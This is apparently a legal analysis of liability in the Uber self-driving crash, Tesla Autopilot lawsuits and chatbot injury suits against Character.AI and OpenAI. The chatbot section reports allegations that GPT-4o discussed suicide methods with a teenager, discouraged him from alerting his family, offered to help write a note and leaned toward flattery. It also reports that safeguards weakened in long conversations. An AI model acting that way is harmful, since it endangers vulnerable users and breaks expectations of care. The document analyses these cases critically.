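The case returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The records against her were strong. Her video streaming account had played a television show throughout the drive, and the in-car camera showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

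Vasquez told federal investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the streamed show while looking at work messages on her company phone. If that was true, Uber's own messages had distracted her. The streaming records show only that the show was playing, so they can't establish whether she was watching it.

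Her lawyers also used what had come out about Uber, arguing that the company shared the blame because it had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, so no jury decided how to divide the blame between her and Uber. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber's critics disliked this division of blame. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that it was inconsistent, because the Board had accepted that people lose vigilance when they monitor a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had driven the route in self-driving mode 73 times. Green's criticism is fair when applied to lapses of attention, but it is less convincing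 as an explanation for streaming a television show.

### Why a civil jury would not have seen the Board's conclusions

If Herzberg's family had sued, they could not have shown jurors the NTSB's conclusions about Uber. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code prohibits using any part of a Board accident report in a civil suit for damages from that accident. The Board investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and companies have less reason to be guarded with its investigators if its conclusions can't be used against them in court.

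Under the Board's regulations, which courts have generally followed, the bar covers the Board's own report but not the factual reports of its investigators. The Board's report contains its analysis and its finding of probable cause, so the family's lawyers could not have quoted its conclusion that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture". They could have offered the investigators' reports on automation and operations, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. Those reports contain the second-by-second timeline, Uber's reason for the braking delay and the finding that Uber had no formal safety plan. Uber would have struggled to dismiss them as the work of outsiders, because one of its managers belonged to both investigating groups.

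The statute does not protect a company's own documents either. The family could have demanded Miller's email and the phone violation records in discovery, and hired an expert to draw the same conclusions as the Board.

The bar applies only to civil suits for damages, so it would not have stopped Vasquez from trying to use the Board's conclusions at a criminal trial. Those conclusions would have hurt her case as well as helped it, because the first was that she had caused the crash.

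### What Uber changed and published

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned internal and external reviews. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. By then it had removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it accounted for jaywalking. Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a way to rank braking commands, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

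Uber reran the crash data through a new version of the software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation was Uber's own, but the company had little to gain from exaggerating how easily it could have prevented her death. A plaintiff generally couldn't use changes made after the crash to prove negligence. However, the NTSB's investigators noted that before the crash Uber had already planned some technical and operational changes, and records of those plans could have shown that it knew about particular weaknesses.

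The company also set up an independent safety department, let any employee ask for testing to stop, and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. In November 2018 it published a safety report, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, and in 2019 a framework for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, at the end of 2020. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, blamed the crash on an organisation that had not put safety first, but praised Uber's cooperation.

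### Negligence and conscious disregard

A suit by the family would have rested mainly on negligence. Strict liability fits poorly because it applies to companies that sell or supply a product, and Uber was still testing this one. The family would probably have won even without Uber's internal records, since an employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause on the job. The records would have been more useful for showing that Uber itself was careless, which could reduce the share of fault that jurors assigned to Herzberg and might justify punitive damages.

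Uber's best defence to a negligence claim is that prototypes make mistakes and it had planned for them. It trained an operator for three weeks, banned phones and told her to keep her hands by the wheel. Herzberg was crossing illegally in the dark, in front of an approaching car, and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The family's best answer is that Uber's whole plan depended on the operator's attention, which it had good reason to doubt and rarely checked. The cameras were already in the cars, so watching more of the videos would have cost little. A finding of negligence seems very likely on this record.

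Whether Uber consciously disregarded the risk is much harder to decide. Arizona courts require clear and convincing evidence of an "evil mind", which can include knowingly exposing others to a substantial risk of serious harm. The family would have argued that Uber caught 18 operators using phones, removed the second operator partly to run more cars, and kept testing after Miller warned the head of the division.

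Uber would have replied that it punished every violation it recorded, that it had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system and delaying the brakes, and that five days was not long to investigate a broad complaint from a departing manager. It could also have said that nobody had warned it that the software discarded an object's history, since no such warning appears in the NTSB's account or the published parts of Miller's email.

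Uber has the stronger side of this argument on the public record, mainly because nothing in it shows a senior manager accepting that someone might die. The documents most likely to change that are any objections staff raised in 2017 to removing the second operator, and whatever Meyhofer and the others wrote after reading Miller's email. A civil suit would have forced Uber to hand them over.

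## The Tesla Autopilot cases

Tesla relied on unpaid customers to do a job similar to that of Uber's paid operators, who supervised an unfinished driving system. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. After several fatal crashes, families brought product liability suits arguing that Tesla knew drivers would stop watching. A California jury cleared the company in 2023. Two Florida cases arose from crashes less than two months apart. In one, a Florida appeal court refused in February 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages. In the other, a federal jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages six months later.

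### The Lee verdict and the steering analysis

In June 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 veered off a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and badly injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The passengers and Lee's estate sued in Riverside County, alleging that Autopilot had steered the car off the road.

The plaintiffs had an internal 2017 safety analysis that seemed to describe the crash in advance. In it, Tesla staff had identified an "incorrect steering command", in which the system turned the wheel too far. The plaintiffs' lawyer told jurors this was a known defect. Tesla's lawyer replied that the staff had been listing theoretical problems, and that Tesla had then built a safeguard to stop Autopilot from making such a turn. Tesla also said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether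 Autopilot was on.

In October 2023 the jurors found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, the smallest majority that California accepts in a civil trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* attributes the result to the driver's drinking and describes the decision as easy, but the narrow vote suggests that it was not.

The 2017 document was a safety assessment, and a good one lists many alarming possibilities. It proves that Tesla foresaw a bad steering command, which would matter for negligence or failure to warn, but not that one occurred in Lee's car, which the jurors had to decide. It also helped Tesla argue that it had acted in good faith, because its engineers had found the hazard before anyone was hurt, but that defence also depended on the safeguard. A company that can produce a list of hazards but no record of what it did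 about them is in a much worse position.

Tesla avoided another trial in April 2024 by settling with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The terms are confidential. The family's lawyers had obtained a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, told the head of Autopilot that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. This is better evidence of what senior managers knew than most of what the Florida plaintiffs had, but the case settled before a jury could weigh it. Tesla has continued to settle some of these suits, most recently in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

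### Banner and the state-of-the-art defence

Early one morning in March 2019, Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot in his Model 3 on a Florida highway and set the speed to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit. About ten seconds later, the car hit the side of a truck trailer crossing the road. The car did not brake, and it detected no hands on the wheel in the eight seconds before impact. The trailer sheared off the roof and killed him.

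In Florida, plaintiffs need a judge's permission to claim punitive damages. The trial judge, Reid Scott, gave it to Banner's estate after finding evidence that Tesla's managers knew Autopilot was defective. His main grounds were that Tesla did not deal with the known danger of cross traffic, misrepresented the technology in its advertising, let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and checked their attention by sensing force on the steering wheel instead of watching them with a camera.

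Tesla appealed and won. Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, wrote for three judges that the estate had not met Florida's unusually strict standard. The statute requires a plaintiff to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, and it defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's life, safety or rights. The Florida Supreme Court also requires the negligence to be as serious as that needed for a manslaughter conviction.

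The leading case on that standard, *Chrysler Corp. v. Wolmer* (1986), resembles the Ford Pinto case. A car's fuel tank exploded after a rear-end collision and killed a woman in the back seat, and jurors awarded $3 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award because Chrysler's conduct did not show a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". California's courts had upheld a larger award against Ford five years earlier.

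Kuntz took his definition of manslaughter from Florida's standard criminal jury instructions, under which carelessness is criminal only if the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that death or serious injury was "likely". A plaintiff therefore doesn't strictly have to prove what managers knew. It is harder to prove that death or serious injury was "likely". Nearly every trip on Autopilot ends safely, so Tesla could know that some inattentive drivers would die and still deny that death was likely on any given trip. Across hundreds of thousands of cars, though, even a rare kind of misuse is almost certain to kill somebody. Kuntz did not say whether he meant the risk per trip or the risk across all cars, and that choice could decide most cases about widely used software.

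He based the decision mainly on the state of the art, the best the industry could do at the time. He wrote that Tesla's features were "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. He added that Tesla was not liable for leaving out technology that nobody had yet built and Tesla had never advertised.

The defence is fair in principle. Another Florida statute requires jurors to judge a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the product, which guards against hindsight. A company that follows accepted practice also has some reason to think it is behaving acceptably. But the defence doesn't address all of Scott's grounds. Tesla could have used existing technology to keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, and Kuntz did not discuss that ground separately. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a rival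 system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera. Compliance with standards also means less when the standards require little. The best-known one, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), classifies Autopilot as Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it, but does not specify how a carmaker should keep the driver attentive.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

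On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going about 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

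Most of these facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims in *Benavides v. Tesla* could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked for any of them nor warned McGee. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brakes.

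McGee's own statements made it hard to blame Tesla alone. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later agreed that watching the road was his job, even with Autopilot on. But he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Bloom dismissed the claims for manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and the victims were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims went to trial. Both were strict liability claims, so Tesla's state of mind mattered mainly for punitive damages.

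The plaintiffs alleged that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly, and had not designed the car to brake for an obstacle outside its lane. For the first claim, they could cite the owner's manual, which said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Autopilot still worked on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, because Tesla left customers to enforce that limit. By contrast, Uber's test car was inside its operational design domain when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

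### How the plaintiffs proved what Tesla knew

The plaintiffs' best evidence of Tesla's knowledge was a warning from outside the company. The NTSB investigated the 2016 death of an Autopilot user, and in 2017 it recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and develop better ways to detect when a driver was not paying attention. Tesla was one of six carmakers that were sent the recommendations, and it did not respond.

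An outside warning like this has some advantages over an internal email. The plaintiffs didn't need discovery to find it, Tesla couldn't claim it was privileged, and nobody could dismiss it as one engineer's complaint. The Board's warning was also specific, describing one danger and one remedy, and it came well over a year before McGee bought his car. Robbie Miller's complaint to Uber covered a whole test programme and came five days before a death. Tesla argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates carmakers, had rejected the Board's advice. However, the letter Tesla cited dates from June 2020, so the company could not have relied on it in 2019.

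A company that knows about a danger is more at fault if it could easily have dealt with it. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, wrote that Tesla had the technology to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that road. The car's behaviour supports his claim, because the software applied a 45-mile-per-hour limit when the car was not on a highway and could presumably also have disabled automatic steering.

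Public statements made up much of the remaining evidence. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although Tesla had staged parts of the video and one of its cars had crashed during filming. In September 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car should not hit it. These statements help show what buyers might expect, but they are weaker evidence that Musk knew the system was dangerous, because he may have believed them.

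Some of the evidence did come from Tesla, which had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Tesla could point out that about 93 percent of the drivers had not made this mistake, while the plaintiffs could argue that 7 percent is a lot of people to be wrong about whether they need to watch the road. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert on the design, admitted that she had no study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

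The car's logs were more damaging. For the rest of a trip, Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores too many warnings. McGee had triggered this lockout 23 times in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout.

A log that nobody reads is poor evidence that a company knew about a particular driver. Tesla (2025) weakened this argument in its post-trial motion by pointing out that it continually reviews Autopilot data to improve safety, and that it introduced the lockout in 2016 to deter misuse. Both facts suggest good faith, but a company that studies its data closely should notice that drivers can cancel the main penalty for inattention by stopping for a few seconds.

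### Why the judge did not follow Banner

Tesla argued that the *Banner* decision, then four months old, ruled out punitive damages. Bloom disagreed. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit, because it had refused to restrict Autopilot even though it could have done so and had received the warning. She relied on the Board's recommendation, Moore's report and Tesla's public statements. She left aside a December 2023 recall, in which Tesla changed Autopilot's controls after NHTSA criticised them.

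She gave two reasons for treating *Banner* differently. The appeal judges had a less developed record because they were deciding whether the estate could add a claim to its complaint. They also seemed to have had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it.

The first reason is weak. As Tesla pointed out, Banner's estate had asked to add the claim after discovery, and Kuntz wrote that "the record" did not support it. Evidence too weak to justify adding a claim can hardly prove it. Bloom's point about knowledge is also doubtful, since the estate had cited government warnings and eight similar crashes. Her point about Tesla's ability to fix the problem is stronger. Kuntz had excused the company for not providing technology that didn't exist, and that reasoning does not apply to a restriction Tesla could have programmed.

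### What the jurors were allowed to consider

By the end of the trial, much of the evidence that had persuaded Bloom to let the jury consider punitive damages could no longer be used for that purpose. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises a July 2025 order in which she applied the federal bar on the NTSB board's accident reports, even to reports on other crashes. The table combines that summary with Tesla's account of her later rulings.

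| Evidence | Origin | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Board reports | Outside investigators | None |
| Musk's general statements about Autopilot | Publicity | What an ordinary buyer would expect, but not punitive damages |
| 211 accident reports from NHTSA | Outside regulator | Only that Tesla had notice |
| Earlier crashes that Tesla admitted knowing about | Tesla's answers in the lawsuit | That Tesla was aware of them |
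| Tesla's handling of the crash data | Its conduct after the crash | Whether the car was defective, but not punitive damages |

Bloom ruled out Musk's statements as a basis for punishment because McGee had not heard them and they therefore had not caused the crash. She told the jurors not to infer that a defect had caused the other crashes. Those crashes could be evidence of what Tesla knew about McGee's car only if they happened before his.

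According to Tesla, the plaintiffs had two remaining grounds for punishing it: how it had developed Autopilot and how it had responded to earlier crashes. On development, they relied on deposition testimony from Akshay Phatak, who spoke for the company. They made the same kind of argument that had worked against Toyota, saying that Tesla had never studied whether drivers obeyed its warnings or how quickly people had to react to avoid an accident.

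Tesla said Phatak had also confirmed that the company studied drivers' awareness of their surroundings and tested how well its monitoring worked. It quoted a trial document according to which its engineers had considered that drivers might "fail to pay attention" or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and had designed warnings for those cases. This is a respectable defence to a charge of not caring, but by making it Tesla also concedes that the misuse was foreseeable, which helps the plaintiffs on the design claim.

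### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

Shortly after the crash, McGee's car sent Tesla a record of what its sensors and software had been doing. When the plaintiffs asked for this record, Tesla said it did not have it. The plaintiffs hired an independent researcher, who recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla then found its copy on its servers. Its lawyers conceded that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

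The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had prevented the Florida Highway Patrol from getting the data, rather than merely mishandling it. They called three witnesses to testify only about how the company had handled the data. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted, and had learned a great deal from it.

According to Tesla's motion, Bloom had rejected the argument before the trial that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations connected with the data. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although a judge can find that a company deliberately broke its disclosure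 duties without finding that it meant to deprive its opponents of evidence. Severe sanctions for lost data require a finding of that intent, and in this case the data had survived.

Bloom's treatment of the episode at trial was awkward. She decided, after the jurors had heard the evidence, that it had no bearing on punitive damages because nothing Tesla did with the data afterwards could have injured anyone. But she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla objected that strict liability has nothing to do with guilt. The plaintiffs' argument has some logic, because a company that hides a record probably thinks the record is damaging, and that is weak evidence that something went wrong with the car. Still, jurors could easily have used the same evidence to punish Tesla for a cover-up, which they were not supposed to do. Cummings, who was not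 on the jury, told a reporter she guessed that they had.

The episode probably hurt Tesla more than the data would have if the company had handed the record over at the start. The car had detected the Tahoe without braking, which helped the plaintiffs. Tesla could point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, but it had no comparably good explanation for why an outsider had to find the record.

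### The verdict in numbers

In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the harm and McGee 67 percent. They valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, whose lawyers had asked for $54 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

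In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jurors that Tesla was worth about $77 billion, or roughly $33.7 million for each day since the crash, and described $236 million as a rounding error. The argument resembles the reasoning of the Pinto jurors, who wanted damages higher than Ford's profit on the car.

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant". The statute does not specify whether this means a plaintiff's whole loss or only the defendant's share of it, and $72 million in punitive damages depends on the answer. The U.S. Supreme Court has also suggested that when compensation is large, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of the compensation.

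| Rule | Base (millions) | Punitive damages (millions) | Tesla's total bill (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment as it stands | None | $200.00 | $242.57 |
| Three times the whole loss | $129.00 | $200.00, under a cap of $387.00 | $242.57 |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.57 | $127.71 | $170.28 |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 | $42.57 | $85.14 |
| No punitive damages | None | $0 | $42.57 |

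The punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the whole loss.

Florida relaxes its cap on punitive damages when a defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and knew that its conduct was unreasonably dangerous. Internal records of what managers knew and wanted would matter most under that exception. The plaintiffs waived the exception, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla. They may have doubted that they could prove profit was Tesla's only motive, since the company could point to its lockouts, warnings and studies.

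### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She measured the punitive award against the full $129 million, so the cap made no difference. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

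Tesla's main argument on liability is that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its lawyers say the plaintiffs never identified one with all three features they wanted. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a collision from behind. This is a real engineering problem, and Uber gave a similar reason for its braking delay. But the plaintiffs needed to show only one defect that contributed to the crash, not a car with every feature, and restricting where Autopilot works carries no risk of phantom braking.

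The plaintiffs' case is weaker on causation. Their experts admitted that McGee could have sped along the road without Autopilot, and that he might have dropped his phone and looked for it in any car. The plaintiffs answer that Autopilot made him complacent, so he kept his eyes off the road longer than he otherwise would have. This is plausible, but Cummings inferred that McGee reached for the phone because he trusted the car, and McGee himself did not testify to that.

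Tesla says that *Banner* settles the question of punitive damages, because federal courts applying Florida law must normally follow the state's appellate courts. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a manufacturer shouldn't owe punitive damages if it met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The last exemption would go too far, because a company can consciously disregard a danger even if a careless customer contributes more to the accident, and customer misuse was the danger the Board had warned about.

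The plaintiffs rely on the evidence that Bloom found sufficient. They say Tesla knew for years that drivers were misusing Autopilot and could have restricted it, but chose not to because wider use brought in more data and profit. But the jurors never saw the clearest warning. If the appeal judges consider only what the jury was allowed to use for punitive damages, the case looks much more like *Banner* than it did in June 2025.

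Tesla's best argument for a smaller award is that the cap on punitive damages should be based on its share of the loss, not the whole loss. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), jurors found a tobacco company half responsible for a $300,000 loss, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly decide how to read the cap. Still, Tesla's reading makes more sense, because if the whole loss were the base, a company 1 percent responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

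Tesla's comparison with civil penalties is less persuasive. Tesla says the award is over 9,500 times the $21,000 that a federal regulator could fine it for one unsafe car. But a software design is used in more than one car, and the Chamber acknowledges in its brief that fines for a related series of violations can reach $105 million.

On July 9, 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. The court had not ruled as of Electrek's report that month. If it follows *Banner*, carmakers in Florida that meet industry standards will face little legal risk from records showing they knew how customers misused their products. If it upholds the award on Bloom's reasoning, a carmaker that receives a specific warning and has an easy fix will need a record of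 why it didn't use the fix.

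## Chatbot injury suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Most people suing over chatbots have had to allege intent with hardly any internal documents, whereas the families suing Tesla had been through discovery before they told a jury what the company knew. Lawyers for the chatbot plaintiffs work from what AI companies publish, press reports, former employees' remarks and the user's own chats. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, pleaded the company's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning the state believes the rest but can't yet vouch for it.

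### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for chatting with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google for wrongful death and product liability. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers called it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company.

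Garcia's argument about what the founders knew relied heavily on their careers. Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google. Garcia alleged that Google declined to release it over safety concerns, and that they left to launch the technology themselves. She also cited an interview in which Shazeer said that large companies saw too much brand risk in launching anything fun.

If this is true, the founders had heard safety objections to a similar product before they sold their own, so plaintiffs would not need to show that a warning from employees had reached them. But it is weak evidence that the founders foresaw a teenager's suicide, because a company can worry about its brand for many reasons, including chatbots that insult people or get facts wrong.

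In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed and rejected a First Amendment defence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. That clearly covers a missing age check, but a character's reply to a suicidal boy is harder to classify.

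Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding about what the founders knew, but her ruling allowed the suit to continue towards trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes courts asking whether a particular feature works like a conventional product part or safety mechanism, without first deciding whether all software is a product. A company that eventually wins such a case on the law may still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments first.

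In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so Garcia never had to prove her allegations. Several other families suing Character Technologies also told the court they had agreed to settle. The parties did not disclose the terms.

### The records in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later confided in it. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his devices. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death and product liability. They allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to help him write a note.

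The chats gave the Raines a detailed record of what the product did, which the plaintiffs in the Toyota and Tesla cases had to get from experts. But chats can't show what anyone at OpenAI knew or wanted. The family's lawyers at Edelson PC used other records for that in the *First Amended Complaint*, which they filed in October 2025. The complaint seeks punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors.

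OpenAI reportedly answered with a general denial, which rejects all the allegations together (Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*). The table therefore pairs each record with the statement by OpenAI or Altman that comes closest to answering it.

| Record | What the Raines say it proves | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines from 2022, 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI deliberately removed a protection for suicidal users | The terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm |
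| System card for a later model | OpenAI tested GPT-4o unrealistically | GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing |
| Press reports of a one-week safety review | Altman put the launch date before safety | The same testing |
| Resignations of safety researchers | Experts inside the company had lost confidence in it | Altman: people disagree about safety, and the track record is good |
| Moderation scores on Adam's messages | OpenAI detected the crisis and did nothing | ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times |
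| OpenAI's August 2025 blog post | OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened in long chats | None needed on the weakness, which OpenAI admits; the post gives no date for learning of it |

### Changes to the behaviour specification

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines called for the model to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with a behaviour specification called the Model Spec. It told the model to give users who raised mental health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It also said the model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

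The Raines allege that OpenAI made both changes to keep people talking. The documents prove that the wording changed and when, which is more than most plaintiffs have before discovery, but they don't prove the motive. A company might tell its model to stay in a conversation to increase use, or because ending it could leave a suicidal person worse off. Internal drafts and messages could show which reason OpenAI had.

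The original rule was also narrower than the Raines say. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a boy who writes that he feels hopeless isn't requesting such content. Later versions still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and the family's lawyers allege in one passage that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. The family's strongest point is about the combination of rules. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told TIME that "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems."

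The 2025 specification also weakens OpenAI's defence that Adam misused ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed his "unforeseeable use", among other kinds of misuse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But two months before he died, OpenAI had published a warning that the model might cause harm simply by following instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example. Like Tesla's 2017 list of steering hazards, the warning proves foresight, but it could also show good faith if OpenAI can document an adequate safeguard.

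### Testing and the system card

According to the Raines, Altman learned that Google would present a new model on May 14, 2024, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. They cite press reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The Raines also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

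The allegation about Altman is especially important for punitive damages, because he is senior enough that any malice on his part would count as the company's. It is also among the least documented, as the Raines cite no email or meeting record for it. Discovery could therefore decide this part of their case.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the process "squeezed", but that team assesses catastrophic risks. The week of testing may therefore not have been the testing that mattered, even if it was as rushed as the plaintiffs say. According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. The records of that testing, with their dates and pass marks, would be far better evidence than either side's description of it.

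The Raines try to show what the testing missed by citing the system card for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, which OpenAI published in August 2025. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. In this one, GPT-4o scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns.

This is good evidence for the negligence claim, because people have long conversations with chatbots and the longer test was evidently feasible by 2025. It is weaker evidence of conscious disregard, because OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam's death and the card doesn't show that anyone had run such a test before the launch. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty as well as length.

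OpenAI's blog post is closer to an admission of knowledge. On the day the Raines first sued, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". If OpenAI learned this before April 2025 and neither fixed the problem nor warned users, the post supports a claim of conscious disregard. If it learned this later, perhaps partly from Adam's chats, the post shows only that the weakness existed. The Raines' lawyers acknowledge that OpenAI may have discovered the problem in testing or in the months after the launch.

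They read too much into another admission, quoting OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as if it described the model Adam used. The statement was about an update that OpenAI released and withdrew in late April 2025, after Adam had died. That update can't have harmed him, though the statement may still help show that GPT-4o was prone to flattery.

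### Staff departures

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, left a few days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Raines say the rushed launch triggered these departures.

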